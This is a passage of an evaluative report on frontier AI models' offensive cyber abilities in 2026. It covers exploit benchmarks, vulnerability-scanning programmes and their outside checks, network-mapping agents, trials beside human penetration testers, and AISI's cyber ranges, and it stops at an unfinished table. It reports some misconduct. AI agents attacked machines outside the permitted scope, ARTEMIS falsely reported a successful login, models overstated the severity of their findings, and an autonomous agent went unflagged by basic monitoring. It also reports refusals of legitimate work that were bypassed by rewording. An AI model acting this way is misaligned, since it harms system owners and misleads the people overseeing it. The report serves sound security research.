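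The ExploitGym scores are hard to compare with those from May. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks, or 13.4%, in the test by Wang and colleagues. By June its score was 25.95%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The model was the same, so differences in the test, such as the time allowed, probably account for most of the increase. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without a time limit, though it says this made little difference. GPT-6 Astra is better compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran under the same conditions and solved about 110 fewer tasks.

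OpenAI was also concerned that its models might have seen the ExploitBench flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, using official releases of Chrome as well as V8. GPT-6 Astra ran its own code in 39.0% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits.

GPT-6 Astra's 100% on the older test means it completed every exploit, so partial credit cannot explain the drop to 39.0% on the newer test. Exposure to the older flaws in training may explain some of the difference. The newer flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI says some may not allow an attacker to run code. The newer result is probably a better guide to how the model handles a recently disclosed flaw, though 20 flaws is a small sample.

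During this test, GPT-6 Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and chained them together. OpenAI reports that in separate assessments led by experts, the model found new flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an exploit that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. The model also combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. These results are closer to a complete attack than either benchmark. However, OpenAI does not name the products, give the number of failed attempts or say how much guidance the experts provided.

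### Tedium and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues argue that AI will especially weaken protections that make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible", because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and cheaply. They expect hard barriers to remain important. Their examples are address randomisation and the rule that a piece of memory may hold either changeable data or runnable code, but not both.

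Whether a protection stops an attack or only makes it more tedious can depend on the situation. Address randomisation, for example, can force an attacker to guess part of a memory address. If four binary digits are unknown, one guess in 16 will be correct on average, and the attacker can keep trying if the program restarts after each crash. With 28 unknown digits, only about one guess in 268 million will be correct. In ExploitGym, some agents found an approach that left only a few digits to guess, so randomisation made their exploits more tedious but didn't stop them.

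The results for the weaker models in ExploitBench support the distinction. Lee and Brumley found that these models usually stopped trying to escape V8's sandbox with turns to spare, so more time alone would probably not have helped. If the sandbox had only added tedious work, they should often have run out of turns. It was a hard barrier for these models, but Mythos Preview got past it with 21 flaws in the same number of turns, and GPT-6 Astra later completed all 41 exploits.

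Hard barriers can therefore become less effective as models improve. Address randomisation in Linux worked as intended by forcing Mythos Preview to find an address before it could use a write flaw, but the model repeatedly managed to find one. In one case, it did not need a memory flaw to do this, because the kernel deliberately gave ordinary programs an address that revealed the kernel's location.

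A model's chance of completing a whole attack can rise much faster than its chance of completing each step. Suppose an attack has four independent steps. If a model has a 30% chance of completing each one, its chance of completing all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If a better model has a 90% chance at each step, its chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Tripling the chance at each step makes the whole attack 81 times as likely to succeed. Real steps are not fully independent, but a chain that one model fails to complete may still be fairly easy for a model that is only moderately better at each step.

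Defenders still benefit when an attack requires a chain of flaws. An attacker who needs four flaws must find all four, and defenders can break that chain by repairing any one of them. Protections also helped considerably in ExploitGym, even against the strongest models.

The failures with remote Linux attacks and the virtual machine monitor are the best evidence in Anthropic's account that barriers can hold. Several thousand scans should have overcome a protection that only made attacks tedious. Remote attacks are probably harder because the attacker can often only send messages and may learn little from a failure, while someone with an account on the machine can run their own program, rearrange memory and see what happens.

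Both failures involved one model in the spring of 2026. Neither of OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra reports an attempt on either kind of target. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

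## Outside checks on the developers' claims

In April 2026, readers had to take most of Anthropic's results on trust, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and their details were secret. Since then, partner companies have described their own tests of Mythos Preview, open-source maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) have counted the reports they received, and a competitor has looked for the same flaws with much cheaper models. Nearly all of this work started from source code, so it provides more evidence about finding and combining flaws than about recovering source code.

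### The estimate of thousands of severe flaws

Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that they had found thousands of further flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports by hand. They chose the same severity level as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if the contractors agreed as often on the remaining reports, Anthropic had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

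If the 198 reports were drawn at random, the margin of error on the 89% would be only about four percentage points. But Anthropic was sending contractors its highest-severity findings first, and Carlini and colleagues do not say how they chose the 198. They also do not say whether the contractors saw the model's rating before giving their own; seeing it could have influenced them. The 98% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a flaw that drops from high to medium is still "within one level" but no longer counts as severe.

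The review also did not establish whether the flaws were new or whether the maintainers would agree with the ratings. Maintainers often know things a contractor does not, such as whether another part of the program already rejects the dangerous input.

A larger check in May gave a lower figure. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had by then rated 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of them. They judged that 90.6% were real flaws and that 62.4% were real and of high or critical severity. Applying the second rate to all 6,202 gives about 3,870 severe flaws. That is consistent with the claim of "thousands", but more than a third of the reviewed findings were either less severe than the model had rated them or not real flaws.

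### Companies that tested the model

Cloudflare, whose network protects millions of websites and applications, tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, with fewer false alarms than human testers. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives no totals but explains more about what the model added.

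Cloudflare also tried other leading models with its harness, and they found quite a few of the same flaws. They would describe an interesting flaw well but stop before establishing whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity flaws into one more serious exploit. It also wrote code to trigger a suspected flaw, ran it, and revised its theory if nothing happened. This made its reports easier to check, because a working demonstration proves that the flaw is real.

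Cloudflare needed a system of many agents to get these results. A single agent working through 100,000 lines of code could usefully cover about 0.1% of it before running out of context, so the company ran around fifty agents at once, each looking for one kind of flaw in one area. A separate agent tried to disprove each finding, and others traced whether an outsider's input could reach the faulty code.

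Cloudflare also reported problems. Projects in C and C++ produced more false alarms than those in languages that prevent memory errors. Some of the model's patches fixed the original flaw but broke other code. The model also sometimes refused legitimate security work, then agreed to the same task after an irrelevant change in wording or setting. Cloudflare was a Glasswing partner and sells the kind of protection its post recommends, but it had little to gain from reporting these failures.

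XBOW, which sells automated security testing of live websites, ran a more controlled comparison on open-source web applications with known flaws. A model passed only if it produced a working demonstration within 80 actions. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models also had the source code. For example, if Opus 4.6 had missed 50 of 100 flaws, a 42% reduction would mean Mythos Preview missed 29.

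Mythos Preview was weaker at confirming that a flaw was exploitable, and it tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice. XBOW also asked models to judge whether borderline scripts were safe to run against a customer's site. Mythos Preview was right in 77.8% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 81.2%. Mythos Preview did worse because it more often applied the rules literally and missed their purpose.

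Ziegler also found that another model, given more time, could achieve better accuracy for the same estimated cost, so the most capable model may not be the best choice for someone with a fixed budget. XBOW has a commercial reason to stress live testing and the use of several models because it sells both, but its measurements support the point. Removing access to the live site hurt performance more than removing the source code.

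XBOW's account includes one of the few outside assessments of reverse engineering. Ziegler calls those results "among the most striking" and says the model reasoned well about firmware for unusual processors. He does not say how many programs were tested, how often the model succeeded or how it compared with a human analyst, so his assessment supports Anthropic's claim about closed-source software only in general terms.

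### What maintainers counted

The most detailed count comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the first scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Someone with access to Mythos ran it on about 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes a second set of findings, which arrived in November from a scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. He does not know which model the service uses.

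| Verdict of curl's developers | Scan in May 2026 | Scan in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

All six confirmed vulnerabilities were low severity. The May report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that those tools had found the easier bugs first, and that the model might do better on other software.

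Curl was a hard target, but it still had flaws. Its October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including only the third since 2021 that the project had rated high severity, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Some may have entered the code after May, but the first scan probably missed others. That scan was also run only once, whereas Anthropic often ran its searches hundreds of times.

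The November success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem in the code, but only 5 (11%) described what curl's developers consider a vulnerability. The developers had recently become stricter about what counts as one, but they still found that these reports were more likely to describe an ordinary bug than were the other reports they had received in 2026.

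Anthropic measures something closer to the higher figure. Its "true positive rate" includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker could not normally reach the code. The company calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

Maintainers elsewhere have also lowered the model's severity ratings. About five months after Glasswing launched, Garrity, writing for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' in Anthropic's public ledger. Of the findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The gap across all findings may be wider, because maintainers usually record a severity only when they publish a security advisory, which they have no reason to do for a report they reject.

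Garrity also doubted the true positive rate because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This evidence is weaker because Anthropic says it also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and issues a new hash, so a withdrawn finding may still be real.

Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier review, VulnCheck described a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Finding such flaws again has little practical benefit, though neither case means that the model copied a known answer.

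Curl is not typical of the whole programme. The flaws that Anthropic has since made public include one in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that would let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Another, in the messaging software Rocket.Chat, gave strangers an administrator's rights. Outsiders can now check these cases, but they could not check most of the claims in April, when VulnCheck could find only 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

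The table shows how the programme has grown. The May figures are from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) and the November figures from Anthropic's dashboard, which covers other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
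| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, these findings had received 230 CVE entries and 503 GitHub advisories, though one flaw can have both. The share of reported flaws with a known patch had doubled, from 6% to 12%. Patched flaws were still under 2% of everything the models had flagged, and outside firms had reviewed about one in six of the candidates. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

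The low number of patches doesn't mean the other findings are false, because fixing a flaw takes human work, often by volunteers. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to report more slowly. Curl's developers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July.

### Cheaper models and the same flaws

AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, tested whether Anthropic's best-known discoveries required Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how the company gave the faulty code from FreeBSD and OpenBSD to small models or open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The models had one attempt and no tools.

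All eight models identified the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. They had much more difficulty with the OpenBSD flaw, which occurs when the code compares numbers so far apart that it gets the wrong result. One small model explained this flaw completely and another came close, but most failed, including one that described the code as "robust".

Choosing the code in advance removes much of the difficulty. In the FreeBSD test, the models received the right function and were told that the crucial length came from a network message. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw. Someone searching a whole operating system must work out which of its many thousands of functions to examine and which facts from elsewhere in the program matter.

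A model that looks for flaws must also recognise safe code. After a reader raised this point, AISLE showed six of the models both the faulty FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 trials, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only one model was right every time. As with the search for backdoors, a model that flagged safe code that often would raise so many false alarms in a large program that the few real flaws would be hard to find.

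Fort accepts that the experiment does not show small models can find such flaws unaided. He argues that the surrounding system can compensate for the model's limits by narrowing the search and filtering the results. Anthropic's own method also ranked files and used a second agent to review findings.

AISLE then tested this argument on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner built around GPT-5.4 nano, then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model.

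1. The model writes a short briefing on each file, noting where outside input enters.
2. It searches the file for common kinds of memory error.
3. It reviews each suspected flaw several times, looking up related code elsewhere in the project, and discards those it no longer believes.

Of the hundreds of findings that remained, AISLE's staff examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one bug and prepared a fix. Another finding, a memory error about 26 years old, was still under investigation when Fort wrote. The company's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100 in total.

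The filtering also helped with repaired code. Six models scanned the whole file that contained Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw and found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. When they scanned the repaired version, they wrongly reported the flaw in 1 of 18 runs. That count excludes any other false alarms in the file.

This is a good answer to the objection that cheap models succeed only with selected snippets, but less convincing evidence that they can replace stronger models. Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 findings were real, and the reviewers used AI coding assistants, which may have run on more capable models. He also expects the scanner to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE found with its full system.

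AISLE and Cloudflare both place Mythos Preview's main advantage in exploits, although AISLE is a competitor that was trying to show the model was less special than advertised and Cloudflare is a customer that was impressed by it. In AISLE's tests, the small models could explain why the FreeBSD flaw was dangerous and outline an attack. But when Fort told them that the attack was too large to fit in a single message, none proposed Mythos Preview's solution of spreading it over many. Some suggested other approaches, which he did not test. He writes that Mythos-class models have a real advantage in this kind of step, which uses one flaw repeatedly as a building block.

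### A jump or a trend

Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in May, call the model's ability to develop exploits a "step-change" over earlier models. In June, the Frontier Model Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that the new abilities instead followed a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody. The Forum is an industry-funded non-profit whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

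Meserole first cites SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well AI fixes reported problems in real software. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models reached around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93%, only slightly above the forecast. He also argues that AI had been finding real flaws for almost two years. An AI system found one in the database software SQLite in 2024, a university team found 15 zero-days in the spring of 2025, and Google reported about 20 that summer.

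Neither argument is conclusive. SWE-bench Verified measures ordinary programming, and because scores are capped at 100%, even an enormous improvement in ability would raise the score only a little. The discoveries show that earlier systems could find flaws, but the teams searched different software with different budgets, so their results do not establish a trend. The discoveries are also weak evidence about exploits, which were the subject of Anthropic's claim. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic benefits if its model looks exceptional, and Meserole recommended strengthening existing channels for sharing information about AI risks, one of which the forum runs.

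Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides a more direct test by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which involve exploits, into one index and comparing each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

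Part of the earlier disagreement came from comparing different versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Scores on several older benchmarks were also too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models.

Epoch AI could not tell how much AI had improved at finding flaws. The number of high and critical flaws published by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage, and organisations that search much harder will find more flaws even with the same model. Separating the effect of better models from the effect of more searching would require giving old and new models the same budget on the same code and having people check every report.

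The two positions are therefore easier to reconcile than they sound. The evidence for a jump is good for exploits but weak for discovery, where other models were already capable. Even for exploits, the lead was seven months, so the earlier trend would have reached the same level by about November 2026. Newer models had passed Mythos Preview on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym by September.

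## Mapping networks, and trials beside human testers

An attacker who has compromised one machine has to map the network to reach the data they want. The map covers the machines, the accounts that can log in to them, and the services they run, which are programs that answer requests from other machines, such as requests for a web page or a shared file. It also covers trust, which means that some machines skip certain checks for each other.

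Suppose a small company has a web server, a file server, a payroll server, a printer and a staff laptop. Each of the three servers has a weakness.

| Link | Weakness | Why it looks minor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The web server still shows an old setup guide that contains a trainee's password | The trainee left long ago |
| 2 | The trainee's account still works on the file server, which staff can reach from home | The account can open only a folder of training material |
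| 3 | The payroll server accepts any log-in from the file server without a password | Only staff should be able to use the file server |

In the graph below, an arrow means that an attacker who has reached one point can go on to the next. The numbers refer to the weaknesses.

```
internet --1--> web server --2--> file server --3--> payroll server
                                      |
                                      +-----> printer

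staff laptop (accepts no connections)
```

The numbered arrows form a path from the internet to the payroll server. Closing the trainee's account would remove link 2 and break the path, even though the other two weaknesses would remain. Real networks often have several paths. If the printer also stored an administrator's password for the payroll server, removing link 3 would no longer stop the attack, but removing link 1 or 2 still would, because both paths depend on them.

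An attacker starts without this picture. From the internet, they can see the web server and the file server's log-in page, but the payroll server may be visible only from the file server.

The 2017 theft of data from Equifax, a US credit agency, followed a similar pattern. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers broke into two public web servers through a flaw disclosed two months earlier. On one server they found unencrypted passwords, which they used to get into the database servers and copy data from 48 databases.

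### Why agents lose their way

Standard tools can list a network's machines and services in minutes. It is harder to work out which entries in a long list matter, remember them until they become useful, and give up on the rest. Dead ends are difficult to recognise because a failed log-in looks the same whether the password was wrong or the route will never work.

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 such failures by five AI systems. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. In 42% of the failed runs, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, or used a tool incorrectly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but managed the attack badly. It forgot something it had found earlier (18% of all failures), committed to one route before looking for easier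 ones (16%), kept exploring without attacking (12%), or completed separate stages without connecting them (12%).

These planning problems mattered more in longer attacks. Better tools fixed 68% of the failures on tasks of one to three steps, but 79% of the failures remained on a practice network of five Windows machines, where an attack took five to ten steps.

Those runs used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents seem to forget less. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) report in *Big Enough to Break Out* that an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 broke into three practice machines in every run and never repeated a task. Giving it a written record of its earlier findings did not make it more successful, because it had not been forgetting them.

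Choosing what to pursue was still a problem on a longer target. Claude Opus 5 used up its limit of 60 decisions in all three runs without getting in. It kept splitting its investigation of the same two services into smaller questions, and in two of the runs it never attempted an attack. Three runs on one target are weak evidence, but they suggest a better memory alone would not have helped.

### Incalmo and what models can now do without it

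In 2025, Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested whether better tools could make up for such weaknesses. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, one of them modelled on Equifax's. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to type its own commands, it obtained a valuable file or machine in only 3 of the 40.

The researchers found several reasons for the failures. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the tasks that models attempted had nothing to do with the goal. The models often got the commands wrong even when the task was relevant. Their contexts also filled with the output of earlier commands, which in one case included more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

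The team's system, Incalmo, instead lets the model choose among five actions: scanning a network, searching a machine for information, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges and copying data out. Conventional programs then carry out the action. Incalmo also records what the attack has found in a database and uses it to work out possible paths, so the model doesn't have to keep the whole network map in its context.

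With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained at least one valuable item in 37 of the 40 networks, given five attempts at each. It obtained every valuable item in only 9 networks. Each successful attack cost at most $15.

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the system and tested ten models on ten networks. Without the five actions, no model succeeded on any network. Without direct access to the database and the path-finding program, the models still succeeded, but on one to five fewer networks. A reliable way to carry out each step therefore helped the models more than having the map kept for them. In the three networks where Incalmo failed, the model did not seem to account for machines that only a scan from inside the network can reveal.

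The simulated networks contained only known flaws and had no defenders. Anthropic adds that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new tools.

Later models needed less help. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the simulated Equifax attack in two of five attempts with only standard tools. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had searched its own machine and given up without scanning the target network. Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in that test without Incalmo. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., April 2026) reported that an agent without Incalmo captured 41% of the targets in eight of the Carnegie Mellon networks, including every target in the small and medium-sized networks.

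### Agents and professionals on a university network

Practice networks are too small and change too little to support conclusions about large organisations, according to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing. A live network is a better test because nobody has designed a route through it.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on a university's computer science network. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, or sections, five of which were accessible only through a private connection. Ten professional testers, each with an account with a student's access rights, and several AI agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and counted only the first ten hours of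 work by ARTEMIS, the agent system the researchers had built.

ARTEMIS has a supervising model that hands tasks to other agents, up to eight at once in this trial, and a separate component that checks findings before submission. The researchers ran two versions, one using GPT-5 throughout and the other using several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The table shows the top four places and any other AI systems that found something. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and CyAgent is a simpler research system.

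| Rank of 15 | Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

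The score combines the severity of each finding with its technical difficulty. ARTEMIS's high rank doesn't depend much on combining the two, since its better version also came second on severity alone and third on the number of valid findings. The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two when run in Codex and none when run in CyAgent.

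Three other systems found nothing. Two refused the task, and the third, Incalmo, stalled while it was still exploring the network, although it had succeeded on networks that its developers built. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid sequence of tasks for the stall.

Only 2 of the professionals' 71 submissions were invalid, compared with 2 of 11 for the better version of ARTEMIS and 5 of 11 for the other. In one case, ARTEMIS tried a default password and reported that it had logged in, because the server had returned a code meaning success. But the server had sent it back to the log-in page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

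ARTEMIS also struggled with programs that have graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over Windows machines through a remote-control tool that runs in a web browser. ARTEMIS reported lesser faults in the same tool and moved on. But relying on typed commands helped both versions of ARTEMIS get into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their modern browsers refused its encryption.

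Running many agents at once helped ARTEMIS follow up on its findings. One of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it, while ARTEMIS sent an agent to investigate as soon as a scan found something interesting. The professionals, however, were more likely than ARTEMIS to use a finding to get deeper into the network.

When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It could evidently exploit them, but had either not identified them or stopped looking after finding something less important on the same machine.

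The version with GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour, compared with roughly $60 for a professional. The version that came second was a different one, which cost $59 an hour. Neither version's cost includes the time of the researcher who watched the agents throughout.

The trial had only ten professionals and one run of each version, so the exact ranking could easily have come out differently. The best professional had also prepared a lot before the recorded session. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trial is poor evidence of how the strongest agents of late 2026 would compare.

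### Later trials with people

Agents have since improved quickly on self-contained challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused tasks from an earlier study by RAND, a US research organisation. People with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 had almost never solved the harder ones. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved every task, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. It needed very little guidance, though people occasionally stepped in when a program hung. The agents had newer models than the people did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the person.

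*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from November 2026 that is closer to the university study. The researchers recruited 40 testers, matched them in pairs by experience, and gave one member of each pair Claude Code running an inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each tester had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The model also attacked a copy by itself.

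| | Testers without AI | Testers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

Everyone got into the outer, internet-facing part of the network. The AI working alone found more there than the average tester in either group but never got further, so a large number of findings is weak evidence that an agent can move through a network. The testers who used AI stepped in 1,131 times, nearly half of them to tell the model what to do next. Their choices probably helped the model get past the outer machines, although a tester working without AI got the highest score, 158.

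Yu and colleagues ran the agent on its own with only this model, so a stronger model might have reached the internal network. The comparison between the two groups of testers is more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned the members of each pair and the tester with AI scored higher in 18 of 20 pairs.

Alongside these gains, testers with AI had less control over what they targeted. They made 505 attempts on machines or sections of the network that they had no permission to test, compared with 8 by testers without AI. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but the groups still differed when those four were left out. The AI alone made 73 such attempts.

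### The AI Security Institute's search of its own cloud

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tried several leading models on a system that its own engineers knew well. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a staging environment, a separate copy of the institute's research platform that holds no real data. The platform runs on Amazon's cloud service. In a cloud, the links on an attacker's map are often permissions, such as a setting that lets one account act as another, so a single wrong setting can open a path between systems that should be separate.

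The teams used three methods. In one, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. In another, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information it should not have been able to read. In the third, a security researcher worked with a model and approved each action before it ran.

Both methods that tested the running system found a previously unknown misconfiguration. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. One model found this attack for less than £150 in usage costs. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

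The code review was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of high or critical flaws. It also took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to sort the reports. Many of the flaws turned out to be less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Sometimes the model had missed a protection elsewhere in the code, or had reported something the engineers had done deliberately. Open-source maintainers had similarly lowered the severity ratings of Claude's reports.

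AISI does not say how many reports were wrong. It cannot know how many flaws the models missed, since nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real system. It thinks the models might find more with larger token budgets.

The environment had the same monitoring as the real platform. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, so an organisation with only that system might have had no warning. A more advanced one detected some of the activity, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials.

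### Permission, scope and missing defenders

A trial run with permission is easier than a real attack. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so an agent could scan thousands of machines without losing its access. Testers at the university and AISI also began with a valid account. Their results are better evidence of what an intruder could do after getting in than of how easy it is to get in.

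A known scope also saves work, because the tester receives a list of addresses and doesn't have to find out what the organisation owns. But the rules can make an attacker look weaker. At the university, testers were not allowed to trick staff into revealing passwords, disrupt services or go through outside suppliers, all of which a criminal might try.

The absence of an active defence probably matters most. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders, which could change settings and respond during the attack. On two of the Carnegie Mellon networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when there was no defender and none when it faced the most effective defence. On a simulated company network, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of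 its undefended speed.

These results may overstate what defenders can do in practice. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell security AI or practice networks, and the defender had full control of every machine in one set-up. A simulated network also has no staff whose work a sudden change might interrupt.

Detecting the attacker was not enough to stop it. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the intrusion ten times faster than the stronger model had, but it failed to replace the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

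## Simulated attacks on practice networks

On a cyber range, testers can restore the network after each attempt and give every model the same task. Live networks change from day to day, and few owners would allow repeated attacks on theirs. AISI has used its own ranges since 2024 to measure how much of an intrusion a model can complete without help.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it. The second range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and leads to an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes both ranges. The security company SpecterOps designed and built them, and its page *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI's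 thanks for the work.

The designers arranged the flaws in a sequence, so AISI can count how many steps an agent completes. The agent is instructed to attack and starts with a connection to the network, as if someone had already broken in. The ranges therefore test network mapping, credential theft and lateral movement, but not initial access.

The paper estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones, while AISI later estimated 20 hours in its posts. These estimates give only a rough idea of how difficult the practice network is.

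### From two steps to the whole attack

The paper compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. The best single run by any model, given a larger budget, completed 22.

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of completed steps, and the gains had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. An attacker can buy a larger budget without any skill, and a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

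Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with the larger budget, a gain of nearly two steps per doubling. At that rate, it would need about 380 times that budget, or roughly $32,000 per run, to complete all 32 steps of the range, even if the later steps were no harder than the earlier ones.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that a better model, Mythos Preview, completed all 32 steps on the same budget in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

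| Model on The Last Ones | Token budget | Average steps (of 32) | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
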